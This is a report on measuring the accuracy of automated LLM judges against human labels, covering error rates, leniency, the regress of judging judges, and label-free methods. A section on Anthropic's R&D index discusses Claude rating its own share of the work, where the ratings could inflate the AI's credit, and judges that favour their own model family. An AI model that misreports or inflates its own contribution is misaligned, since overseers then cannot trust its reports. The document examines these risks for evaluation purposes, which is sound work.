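# Qualifying automated judges with human-labelled data: the regress, how it stops, and what a seed set can show

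## Automated judges and how their accuracy is measured

An automated judge is a language model that assesses the output of another system, called the evaluated model, which may answer medical questions, write summaries or turn plain English into database queries. The judge receives the output along with instructions on what counts as good, and returns a verdict of pass or fail or, in some set-ups, a score. The percentage of outputs that pass informs decisions about which model to use and whether to release it.

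People can do the same grading. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) calls human evaluation the gold standard for free-form text, but notes that it is expensive and slow. Simple programs that search an output for a reference answer are cheap, but they mark down correct answers in unexpected wording. A judge handles varied wording better, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that it can grade a very large test set at negligible extra cost. But judges make mistakes that affect the reported percentage, so somebody has to check them. The most direct check is to have people label a limited number of outputs and compare their labels with the judge's.

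hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* describes one such grading task in detail. Users of Honeycomb, a software product, type a request in plain English, and an assistant (the evaluated model) writes the database query. One request was "show me slowest trace", a trace being the record of a single request's path through a computer system. The assistant's query computed the maximum duration but did not group the results by trace, so the user would have seen a maximum over time and still not known which trace was slowest. The verdict on that query was "bad". The judge's instructions contained a description of the query language, some grading guidelines and a few graded examples with the domain expert's reasons. For each new query the judge had to write a critique first and then give its verdict.

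### The seed set and the two-by-two table

The outputs that people have labelled make up the seed set, also called a golden set, a calibration set or an alignment dataset. Each item's human label is the verdict people gave it after settling or recording any disagreement. The definitions below are simplest if we treat the human labels as correct, as Lee and colleagues do.

To test a judge, the evaluator runs it on the seed set and sorts the items into four cells. Take a made-up judge, Judge A, and a seed set with 100 outputs that people passed and 100 that they failed:

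| | People passed it | People failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A passed it | 90 (a) | 30 (b) |
| Judge A failed it | 10 (c) | 70 (d) |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails:

sensitivity = a / (a + c) = 90 / 100 = 0.90

specificity = d / (b + d) = 70 / 100 = 0.70

Discrimination is the judge's power to tell good outputs from bad. For pass/fail verdicts it combines the two rates in a single figure, which statisticians know as Youden's J:

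discrimination = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.60

Judge A passes 90% of the good outputs and 30% of the bad ones, a difference of 60 percentage points, or 0.6. A difference of 1 means the judge makes no errors, and 0 means its verdicts carry no information about quality. If the difference is negative, the judge passes bad outputs more often than good ones, and reversing its verdicts would make it useful.

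The agreement rate ignores the columns and counts every item on which the judge and the people gave the same verdict:

agreement rate = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) = 160 / 200 = 0.80

Some of that agreement would occur even if the judge handed out its passes and fails at random. Cohen's kappa subtracts this part. With P<sub>o</sub> for the observed agreement rate and P<sub>e</sub> for the rate expected by chance,

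kappa = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

Judge A passes 60% of the items and people pass 50%, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60, the same as the discrimination. The two are always equal when exactly half of the seed set is good, but generally not otherwise.

The literature uses the names of these measures inconsistently. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide for programmers, treats FAIL as the "positive" outcome because the judge is there to catch bad outputs, so its "recall" is what this report calls specificity. Discrimination is the same under either convention. All of these figures are estimates. With 100 outputs in a column, sampling error leaves each rate uncertain by several percentage points.

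### Why a high agreement rate can mislead

Few real collections of outputs are half good and half bad. Suppose people would pass 900 of 1,000 outputs. Judge A passes 810 of the 900 good outputs and fails 70 of the 100 bad ones, so it agrees with people on 880 outputs, or 88%. A judge that passes everything agrees with people on all 900 good outputs, or 90%. An evaluator who chose by agreement rate would pick the always-pass judge, which has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a discrimination of zero. Chrome for Developers makes the same point about a judge of company mottos, which could reach 90% without catching a single toxic one.

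The reason is visible in the formula. If g is the share of outputs that are good,

agreement rate = g × sensitivity + (1 − g) × specificity

When g, the share of outputs that are good, is close to 1, specificity has little effect on the agreement rate. Judge A's agreement rate is 0.70 + 0.20g and the always-pass judge's is g, so the always-pass judge has the higher rate when more than 87.5% of the outputs are good.

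| Share of good outputs | Agreement, Judge A | Agreement, always-pass | Kappa, Judge A | Kappa, always-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 90% | 88% | 90% | 0.47 | 0 |
| 98% | 90% | 98% | 0.18 | 0 |

Kappa exposes the always-pass judge, but it also changes with the share of bad outputs. Judge A has the same error rates in all three rows, yet its kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.18 only because bad outputs have become rarer. Comparing kappas from seed sets with different mixes is therefore risky, and it is hard to say what a "good" kappa is in general. Researchers rely heavily on both agreement rates and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, plots 13 studies that report an agreement rate and 10 that report kappa, with kappas from 0.59 to 0.88. The two measures can differ widely on the same data. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*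 (2025), which tested models that are now old, the best two matched human ratings 79% of the time, while kappa between people and models ranged from only 0.34 to 0.44. Without the separate error rates, nobody can tell how much of such a gap comes from lopsided labels and how much from weak judges.

Precision, another popular measure, has the same weakness. With FAIL as the positive outcome, it is the share of outputs failed by the judge that people would also fail. On the balanced seed set, Judge A's precision is 70 / 80, or 88%. Where 90% of outputs are good, it fails 90 good outputs along with 70 bad ones, and its precision drops to 44%. A reviewer can use precision to estimate how many false alarms to expect in one deployment, but it is a poor basis for comparing judges.

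Agreement is still useful on a balanced set. At Honeycomb about half of the queries were failures, so hamel.dev tracked raw agreement between the judge and the expert, which passed 90% after three rounds of revising the instructions. With an even split, discrimination is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so it was roughly 0.80 or more. On a set with one failure in ten, the always-pass judge would also reach 90% agreement.

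Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a more basic argument for discrimination. They start from what an evaluator usually wants, which is to find out whether one model is better than another. The share of outputs that a judge passes is

share passed = sensitivity × g + (1 − specificity) × (1 − g)

Judge A's expected pass rate is 0.30 + 0.60g, where g is the evaluated model's true pass rate. If two models have true pass rates of 60% and 80%, Judge A passes 66% of the first model's outputs and 78% of the second's. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 12 because it is multiplied by the judge's discrimination, 0.60. A judge with low discrimination shrinks real differences until they are lost in the noise, and the always-pass judge reduces them all to zero.

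Choosing a judge by agreement can therefore lead to the wrong choice in practice. Collot and colleagues describe two candidates for detecting safety violations, tested on 1,000 responses of which 8.3% were violations. The first caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses. The second caught 57% and cleared 92%, which gave it higher agreement (0.90 against 0.85) but lower discrimination (0.49 against 0.61). They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, using either agreement or balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and always puts judges in the same order as discrimination. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that best ranked the evaluated models in 75% of cases, against 68% for agreement. The size of that advantage is not very reliable, because the simulation drew the judges' error rates at random from the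 whole range between 0 and 1 and so included very poor judges. The algebra is more reliable, although it assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one evaluated model to the next.

One weakness of discrimination is that it gives both kinds of error equal weight. A judge with sensitivity 0.99 and specificity 0.61 has the same discrimination as one with sensitivity 0.61 and specificity 0.99, but only the second is much use for keeping toxic text away from customers. Evaluators should report both rates as well as their sum.

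### Judges that give scores

Some judges return a number and leave the evaluator to choose a pass mark. Each possible pass mark produces its own sensitivity and specificity. A plot of sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every pass mark is a ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic"), and the area under it, the AUC, summarises the judge without committing to any one pass mark. It also has a plain meaning. Pick one good output and one bad output at random; then

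AUC = P(the good one scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores tie)

An AUC of 1 means that every good output scores higher than every bad one, and random scores would give 0.5. For a judge that only marks outputs as pass or fail, AUC equals balanced accuracy, which is 0.80 for Judge A.

### Discrimination and leniency

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding two points to every score makes every output look better but leaves the AUC unchanged. The AUC therefore measures discrimination but not leniency, which is the tendency to score or pass outputs more generously than people do.

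Suppose that people score outputs from 1 to 8 and pass those with 7 or more, and that a judge gives each output exactly two points more than people would. The judge ranks the outputs perfectly, so its AUC is 1. If the evaluator keeps the pass mark at 7, the judge also passes everything that people scored 5 or 6. Raising the mark to 9 makes every verdict right. Changing the pass mark can't do this for a judge that ranks the outputs in the wrong order. How well pass/fail verdicts discriminate therefore depends on both the judge and its pass mark. If the pass mark is low enough that every output passes, even a judge that ranks perfectly gives the same verdicts as one that always passes.

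Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, makes the same distinction between the ability to discriminate (which it confusingly calls sensitivity) and response bias. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, shifts only bias. Across 168,000 trials with three models, it changed both quantities. The trials tested the models' factual answers, not their grading of other systems, so for judges the result is only a warning that adjusting a setting may change both.

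A pass/fail judge's leniency depends on the balance between its two kinds of error. Judge A wrongly passes 30 outputs of the seed set and wrongly fails 10, so it passes 120 where people passed 100. A stricter judge with the two error rates swapped would have the same discrimination of 0.60 but pass only 80. The overall effect also depends on the share of outputs that are good. Lee and colleagues, who use the same pair of error rates as their running example, show that the two errors cancel when 75% of outputs are good. Judge A's pass rate is too high when the share is smaller and too low when it is larger. For example, when 90% of outputs are good, it passes 84%. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for this.

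Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured a judge that ranks answers well but scores them too high. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked short science answers against lists of ten elements. Zhu had constructed the answers so that the correct verdict on each element was known. Over the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge's totals correlated with the true totals at 0.92. They were also 0.46 elements too high on average, because the judge accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of present ones. The totals would therefore work well for ranking answers, but too many answers would pass if the totals were compared with a fixed pass mark.

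A high correlation with human scores is weak evidence that a judge's scores are right. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hypothetical judge that consistently scores 0.3 points below people, and so has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. Of the 54 real judges they tested, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those matched people's actual scores about as closely as people matched each other, or more closely.

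A judge that marks single answers poorly can also rank whole models well. Thakur and colleagues had judges mark the answers of nine models to 400 trivia questions. Some judges agreed with people on more than 90% of answers but still gave a model a total more than 10 points away from the human one. Mistral 7B, a small model and a mediocre judge of single answers, put the nine models in almost exactly the human order (a rank correlation of 0.98), and so did a program that only looked for the reference answer in the text. Thakur and colleagues compare such judges to a strict teacher who marks everyone too low but ranks the class correctly. The ranking was probably easy, though, because the nine models ranged from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. Two models of similar quality would have been a harder test.

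How lenient a judge appears depends on whose labels it is compared with. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four current automated judges and several human raters decided whether medical answers expressed an appropriate degree of uncertainty. On 50 items, all four judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5, for example, passed 16 answers that the clinician failed and failed one that the clinician passed. The gap was smaller with the more lenient clinician, where only GPT-5.5 was still clearly more permissive and Grok was slightly stricter.

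## Why judging the judge leads to a regress, and what can stop it

Sensitivity, specificity and discrimination all compare a judge with human labels and treat those labels as correct. Since labelling is slow and expensive, an evaluator might prefer to use a second, stronger model as the reference, but then somebody has to check that model too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that evaluators need to test an automated judge on the specific task before relying on it. Some studies have found that such judges give higher grades to outputs from their own model family or to longer answers, and a stronger model may have the same biases.

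### The argument in steps

1. An evaluator should trust a judge's verdicts only if someone has shown that the judge is accurate enough for the purpose.
2. Showing this requires trustworthy reference verdicts on the same outputs.
3. If the reference verdicts come from a second judge, premise 1 applies to the second judge too.

The second judge then needs its own reference verdicts. If those come from a third judge, that judge needs reference verdicts too, and the regress continues for as long as the references come from judges.

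Premise 1 concerns what an evaluator has reason to believe. An untested judge may be excellent, but an evaluator deciding whether to release a medical chatbot can't tell whether the judge is excellent or poor. Premise 2 is easier to dispute. Some researchers try to qualify judges by their agreement with one another, which works only if the judges don't share too many mistakes.

Researchers already build judges of judges. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, survey systems in which a "meta-judge" receives a prompt, an answer and the first judge's evaluation, then confirms, corrects or rejects that evaluation. Li and colleagues combine several meta-judges, discard evaluations that score below a threshold, and report precision gains of over 15% on a benchmark of difficult answer pairs. They could measure the gain without another judge because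 the benchmark's labels reflect which answer is objectively correct. Silva and colleagues list biases shared across models as one of the problems still to solve.

### Three ways the chain can go

If an evaluator keeps asking who checked the reference, the chain of judges never ends, circles back to an earlier judge, or stops at something the evaluator accepts without having another judge check it.

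Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of about the second century, described this difficulty, which philosophers now call the problem of the criterion. We need a reliable method to tell which claims are true, but to show that a method is reliable, we must already know some truths to test it on. Sextus also set out the three outcomes above, and concluded that we should suspend judgement. In 1968 the German philosopher Hans Albert named these outcomes the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Albert thought that none of the three could provide certainty, and that we should stop looking for it and keep our beliefs open to criticism.

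An evaluator can't use an endless chain of judges, because nobody has an unlimited supply of them. Testing judges against each other in a circle is more practical and therefore more tempting, but they can agree without being accurate. Suppose that judges X and Y each pass every output they see. They will agree with each other 100% of the time, even though neither can tell good outputs from bad.

Circular judging isn't always harmful. Wu and colleagues, whose work Silva and colleagues describe, trained a single model to answer prompts, judge its answers and then judge its own judgements. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The model's judgements produced the training data, but the evidence of improvement came from outside that loop. The grader on AlpacaEval 2 is itself a model, GPT-4 Turbo, so a sceptic could ask who checked that grader.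 The benchmark's developers had compared their automated graders with human preferences.

The remaining option is to stop the regress, which Albert regarded as dogmatism if the stopping point is arbitrary. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm defended a version of this that he called particularism, in which we start with particular cases where we take ourselves to know the answer and use them to decide which methods are good. With a seed set, people likewise first settle the verdicts on particular outputs, and evaluators then accept or reject judges by how well they reproduce those verdicts. Chisholm admitted that particularism begs the question against a determined sceptic. It also doesn't explain why the particular cases should come from people and not, for example, from the most capable model available.

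### Two arguments for stopping at human labels

One argument is that people's judgement defines the quality being judged. An answer is helpful to a user if it helped them with what they wanted, and the user is the final authority on whether it did. If a judge calls an answer helpful but the user, after thinking about it, says it was no help, the judge is wrong, because no further fact about helpfulness could show that the user is mistaken.

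From 1889 to 1960, a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre. Nobody could have discovered that the bar was too short, because "metre" meant the length of that bar. In the same way, if human verdicts define the quality being judged, it makes no sense to ask whether those verdicts are accurate. Premise 1 then requires no further check, so the regress ends by definition.

The drawback is that the definition covers only certain people. If helpfulness depends on the users' verdicts, a paid labeller who imagines being a user gives only evidence of what users would say. The labeller might guess badly, so the regress starts again. Honeycomb avoided this by choosing one domain expert to decide which database queries were good. If "good" means "our expert accepts it", the expert's considered verdicts end the regress. But the test then shows only that the judge agrees with this expert, and the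 company still has to find out whether users want what the expert wants.

The other argument treats human labels as evidence about a fact. Whether a medical answer gives the right dose, for example, doesn't depend on what the labellers think, so they could all agree and still be wrong. Stopping the regress at their labels leaves open how accurate the labellers are.

There are two reasons to prefer human labellers to a strong model when checking a judge. People can often get information that the judge lacks by running the query, looking at the patient's notes or asking the user what the request meant. Their mistakes are also less likely to match the judge's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models' mistakes overlap and found that model judges favour models similar to themselves. Neither reason shows that people are right about a given item. Both depend on the task,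 and they are weaker when labellers are hurried, lack the relevant expertise or can't assess the work at all.

A single verdict often involves both kinds of question. In the Honeycomb example, a user asked for the slowest trace. An engineer could be wrong about whether the query identified that trace, because that is a matter of fact. But it is up to the user to say whether they wanted a single trace or a chart of slow ones. An evaluator who separates the two questions can ask the right person about each and will know which answer needs further checking.

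### The objection that people make mistakes too

If automated judges need checking because they make mistakes, human labellers seem to need checking too. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores. Measurement theorists call this convergent validity, and it presupposes that the human scores are valid. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that they always are. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of generated text, in which Howcroft and colleagues found that researchers often gave labellers vague instructions and defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all.

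SummEval, a popular collection of human-rated summaries, illustrates the problem. Its labellers saw five summaries at once and rated each for fluency from 1 to 5, with instructions to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Researchers who later tested judges on SummEval asked different questions. One team asked about grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure, on a scale from 1 to 3. Another told the judge that one star meant "disfluency", which, as Chehbouni and colleagues point out, is a speech disorder. Such a judge may disagree with the labellers simply because it was asked a different question.

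This is also a problem for the argument from definition. People's verdicts can define a quality only if everyone knows what question they were answering, and that question may change as they label. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* highlights "criteria drift", which Shankar and colleagues described in 2024: people refine their criteria as they grade, and some criteria depend on which outputs they happen to see. The first and last labels in a seed set may therefore reflect different standards.

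When labels are evidence of a fact, some of them will be false. Anthropic found mislabelled and unanswerable questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Even a few such errors can lead an evaluator who trusts the labels to choose a flawed judge over a perfect one. Suppose that people mislabel 10 of 200 outputs. A perfect judge then agrees with them on only 190, or 95%, while a judge that makes the same 10 mistakes and no others agrees with them on all 200.

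### Why a fallible starting point can be good enough

The usual reply is that a starting point can be fallible. We rely on eyesight and memory without first proving them reliable, and we stop trusting them when we have a specific reason to, such as poor light. On this view, an evaluator may accept human labels by default and investigate when something looks wrong with them.

A critic will ask why the model doesn't get the same default trust as human labellers. The answer has to rest on a difference in the evidence, not just on the labellers being human. For example, model judges have known biases, and labellers can consult something other than the text in front of them. Such differences clearly favour people for a short answer about a familiar product, but may not for a two-hundred-page legal analysis read by a tired labeller. The reply therefore justifies stopping at human labels for some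 tasks and leaves the question open for others.

A second reply is that the standard and the instrument can improve each other. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang gives the best-known account of how this works in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a study of the first thermometers. The makers of these thermometers faced a regress much like the one about judges. To show that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the true temperatures, which required a thermometer they could already trust.

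Investigators started with bodily sensation. People can feel that boiling water is hotter than ice, and investigators had some reason to trust the earliest temperature instruments, which had no numbered scale, because they generally rose and fell as sensation suggested. Later, investigators used the instruments to correct sensation. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the instrument gives one reading. Investigators accepted that reading over sensation, even though sensation had been their original reason for trusting the instrument.

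The boiling point of water was an obvious fixed point for numbered temperature scales, but careful experimenters found that the temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel and with how the water boiled. They used the steam above it instead because its temperature was steadier. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing any true temperatures, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air thermometers.

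Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, researchers use an imperfect standard to build something better, then correct the standard. Evaluators can do something similar. People label the outputs, the judge grades them, and people recheck the items where they and the judge disagree. Sometimes the judge's instructions need changing, and sometimes the judge's grade reflects something the labeller missed.

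Early thermometers responded to heat regardless of what anyone felt, but a labeller who sees the judge's verdict first is no longer an independent source. The University of New Hampshire page cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw a system's assessment before forming their own usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. People should therefore label each item before they see the judge's verdict.

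If evaluators review only the items on which the judge and the human labels disagree, agreement can rise but not fall, because each review of a pass/fail label either keeps it or changes it to match the judge. Evaluators also never review the mistakes that the people and the judge share. They can find some of these by re-examining a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed.

Regnault's test applies only partly to automated judges. A judge that gives the same output different grades is unreliable, but a judge can be perfectly consistent just by passing everything. The theory of heat also eventually tied temperature to other measurable quantities, and no comparable theory of helpfulness exists. Repeated correction can make labels and judges more coherent, and probably better, but there are fewer outside facts to reveal a mistake they share.

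### Outcomes that need no judge

For some tasks, a mechanical procedure or an experiment determines whether an output is correct, so the regress can stop without a human verdict on each output.

| Stopping point | Tasks it covers | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Program tests | Code with specified behaviour | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| Formal proof checking | Mathematics and verified software | Whether the formal statement says what was intended |
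| Answer key | Questions with one short answer | Whether the key is right |
| Laboratory experiment | Predictions about molecules or materials | Whether the experiment measures the right thing |

Formal proofs stop the regress most firmly. A person or model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. People still have to trust the checking program, but its core is small enough for experts to inspect.

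Tests of ordinary code give weaker assurance. A program that returns the right result on 50 test inputs may fail on the 51st, and a careless test may reject a correct program for printing its answer in an unexpected format. Tests also check only what their author thought of. A program could have confirmed that Honeycomb's query ran and returned a number, but it would have caught the actual fault only if someone had specified beforehand that the answer must identify a single trace.

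These methods suit some kinds of work much better than others. The journalist Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most AI benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks whose results are easy to verify, whereas people may disagree about whether a real piece of work was done well even after it is finished. Scientific fields also differ in how easily results can be verified. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most of the recent discoveries made with AI come from fields such as mathematics, where verification is relatively fast. In the life sciences, verification is more complex and expensive.

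Automated judges are most useful for work these methods don't cover, such as summaries, advice and conversation. An evaluator can still test a judge on problems with known answers, and a judge that can't recognise a wrong sum is unlikely to be good at anything subtler. But a high score on sums is little evidence that it can recognise tactless advice.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

A recent measurement shows how the regress arises in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can do most of the task itself, following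 a broad instruction from a person who oversees the work. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so Claude was rating how much of the work Claude leads. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

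Who led a task is mostly a question of fact, so people's ratings are evidence of what happened. A direct check would compare Claude's ratings of a random sample of the records with ratings by staff who know the work and haven't seen Claude's. Neither Mint nor The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, which carries the Reuters report, gives a figure for how often people agreed with Claude's ratings.

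The low starting figure is somewhat reassuring. If the models generally gave Claude too much credit, and had rated February's work in the same way, the February figure should have been inflated too. But their error rate could have risen since then. In August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with roughly two thirds of it at AL3, just below AL4. If exactly 90% was truly at AL3 or AL4, and the models wrongly promoted one AL3 task in ten but made no other mistakes, the true share at AL4 would be 19% and the other seven points would be error. Ruling this out requires checking the ratings on borderline tasks.

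Staff reports are also imperfect evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because METR's own research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR later examined internal data at the company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Staff reported dramatic benefits from AI, but METR found these reports "challenging to interpret".

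METR's estimate fits the index's general picture, but it concerns the speed of progress, not the share of work that Claude leads, so it can't confirm the 26%. The public summary of the evidence METR saw lists benchmark scores, staff surveys, code counts and about 15 interviews. It doesn't list any comparison between Claude's ratings and people's, but Anthropic redacted the more detailed description.

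Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data, and to have them monitor metrics such as this one. They could make the missing comparison, but the public would then have to decide how far to trust them. This question has already come up with METR, whose *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on commercial and safety grounds but accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check.

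## Qualifying judges without human labels

Skipping human labels can save a great deal of work. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling the output of five models on one programming task took 200 person-hours. By contrast, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) paid $290.50 in *SynthAVE* to have 21 judges each check 12,726 product descriptions.

Cost alone wouldn't justify dropping human labels, but judges' verdicts also contain some information about the judges' accuracy. If two judges agree more often than chance predicts, the most natural explanation is that both can tell good outputs from bad. An evaluator might therefore be able to identify good judges from their agreement alone. In *The Metanym Game*, Nordfors (2026) tried this with twelve models that wrote analogies and graded one another's work. The grading used no answer key, yet the models' final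 ratings correlated at 0.98 with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-written questions.

Researchers have proposed several ways to qualify judges without human labels. Each relies on an assumption that does the work of the labels.

| Method | What the evaluator looks at | Assumption that replaces the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among judges | How often a judge matches the majority | Judges make their mistakes independently |
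| Latent-class models | The full pattern of agreement | As above, and most judges are better than chance |
| Automatic entrance exams | Behaviour such as consistency | Judges that behave this way are accurate |
| Planted defects | Whether a judge fails outputs that somebody has damaged | The damage makes the outputs bad, and in the way real outputs are bad |

### Agreement among several judges

The simplest method is to run several judges on the same outputs, take the majority verdict as the reference, and qualify each judge by how often it agrees with the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the mathematical justification in 1785. He showed that if every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows.

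If three judges are each right on 80% of outputs and their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of outputs (0.8³) and exactly two are right on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right on 89.6%. With nine such judges, the majority is right on 98%, which is probably better than many hurried human labellers.

Independence means that if one judge gets an output wrong, the next judge is no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. Nine copies of the same judge are not independent, so their majority is right on 80% of outputs, the same as each copy alone. A tenth judge that was right where the copies were wrong would get a low mark for disagreeing with them.

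### Inferring error rates from the pattern of agreement

A majority vote counts every judge equally. Latent-class models try to work out which judges deserve more weight. They treat the correct verdict on each output as an unobserved quantity and estimate it together with the judges' error rates. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. In its basic form the calculation runs as follows:

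1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a first guess at the correct one.
2. Calculate each judge's sensitivity and specificity against these guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability that each output is good, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that doctors can estimate the error rates of two medical tests without knowing who is ill, if they apply both tests to two populations with different rates of the disease. For judges, the two populations could be a strong model's outputs and a weak model's outputs. There are six unknowns: two error rates for each judge and a pass rate for each evaluated model. The judges' verdicts on each model's outputs form a two-by-two table with three independent numbers, so the two tables give six numbers from which to estimate the six unknowns. The solution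 is valid only if each judge has the same error rates on both models and the two judges err independently.

A simplified case with three judges, X, Y and Z, shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose that each judge makes both kinds of error equally often, so that its discrimination *d* is twice its accuracy minus 1. For two judges that err independently,

2 × agreement rate − 1 = *d* of one judge × *d* of the other

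If c<sub>XY</sub> stands for the left-hand side for judges X and Y, the three pairs together give

*d*<sub>X</sub>² = c<sub>XY</sub> × c<sub>XZ</sub> / c<sub>YZ</sub>

Suppose X is right on 90% of outputs, and Y and Z on 70% each. If they err independently, X agrees with each of the others on 66% of outputs, and Y and Z agree on 58%. The three values of c are then 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16, so *d*<sub>X</sub>² = 0.64 and *d*<sub>X</sub> = 0.8, from which the evaluator recovers X's accuracy of 90% without any human labels.

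Now suppose that Y and Z are just as accurate as before but usually make the same mistakes. They are both wrong on 25% of outputs, and each is wrong alone on another 5%, so they agree on 90%. X still agrees with each of them on 66%. The same formula gives *d*<sub>X</sub>² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.128.

| Judge | True accuracy | Inferred, independent errors | Inferred, Y and Z share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
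| X | 90% | 90% | 68% |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| Z | 70% | 70% | 95% |

The best judge now looks like the worst, because the calculation attributes all the agreement between Y and Z to accuracy. A majority vote doesn't help either, since it is right on 74% of outputs, while X alone is right on 90%.

The square root also has two possible signs. Judges with discriminations of −0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, which get most verdicts wrong, would agree with each other exactly as often as the independent judges in the example. The evaluator therefore has to assume that most of the judges are better than chance.

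With only three judges, an evaluator can't test the independence assumption, because the full model has seven unknowns (two error rates per judge and the share of good outputs) and the verdicts supply only seven independent frequencies. With more judges, an evaluator can spot a pair that agrees suspiciously often. But if all the judges share a mistake, their verdicts look the same as if they were all correct.

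Nordfors's method closely resembles these models. It removes each judge's leniency, finds the single pattern that best explains the ratings, and counts judges as competent if they follow that pattern. Four of the five models on the resulting judging council were Claude models. They may well have been the best judges of fact in the group, but errors shared within the family could have produced the same council. The correlation with GPQA Diamond doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it concerns a total that combines writing with judging, and the strongest writers were middling judges. Nordfors also limits the method to factual questions, since agreement on matters of taste may reflect only a shared convention.

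### How often judges share errors

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges answered 1,000 items from each of three collections where 100 people had labelled each item. In two of the collections, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the most common human answer.

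In the first collection, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes, with *k* for the number of judges and *r* for the average correlation:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For the nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. The other two collections gave 2.4 and 2.5. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, here 2.6, so adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps.

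The majority vote of the nine judges was correct on 72.0% of items. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

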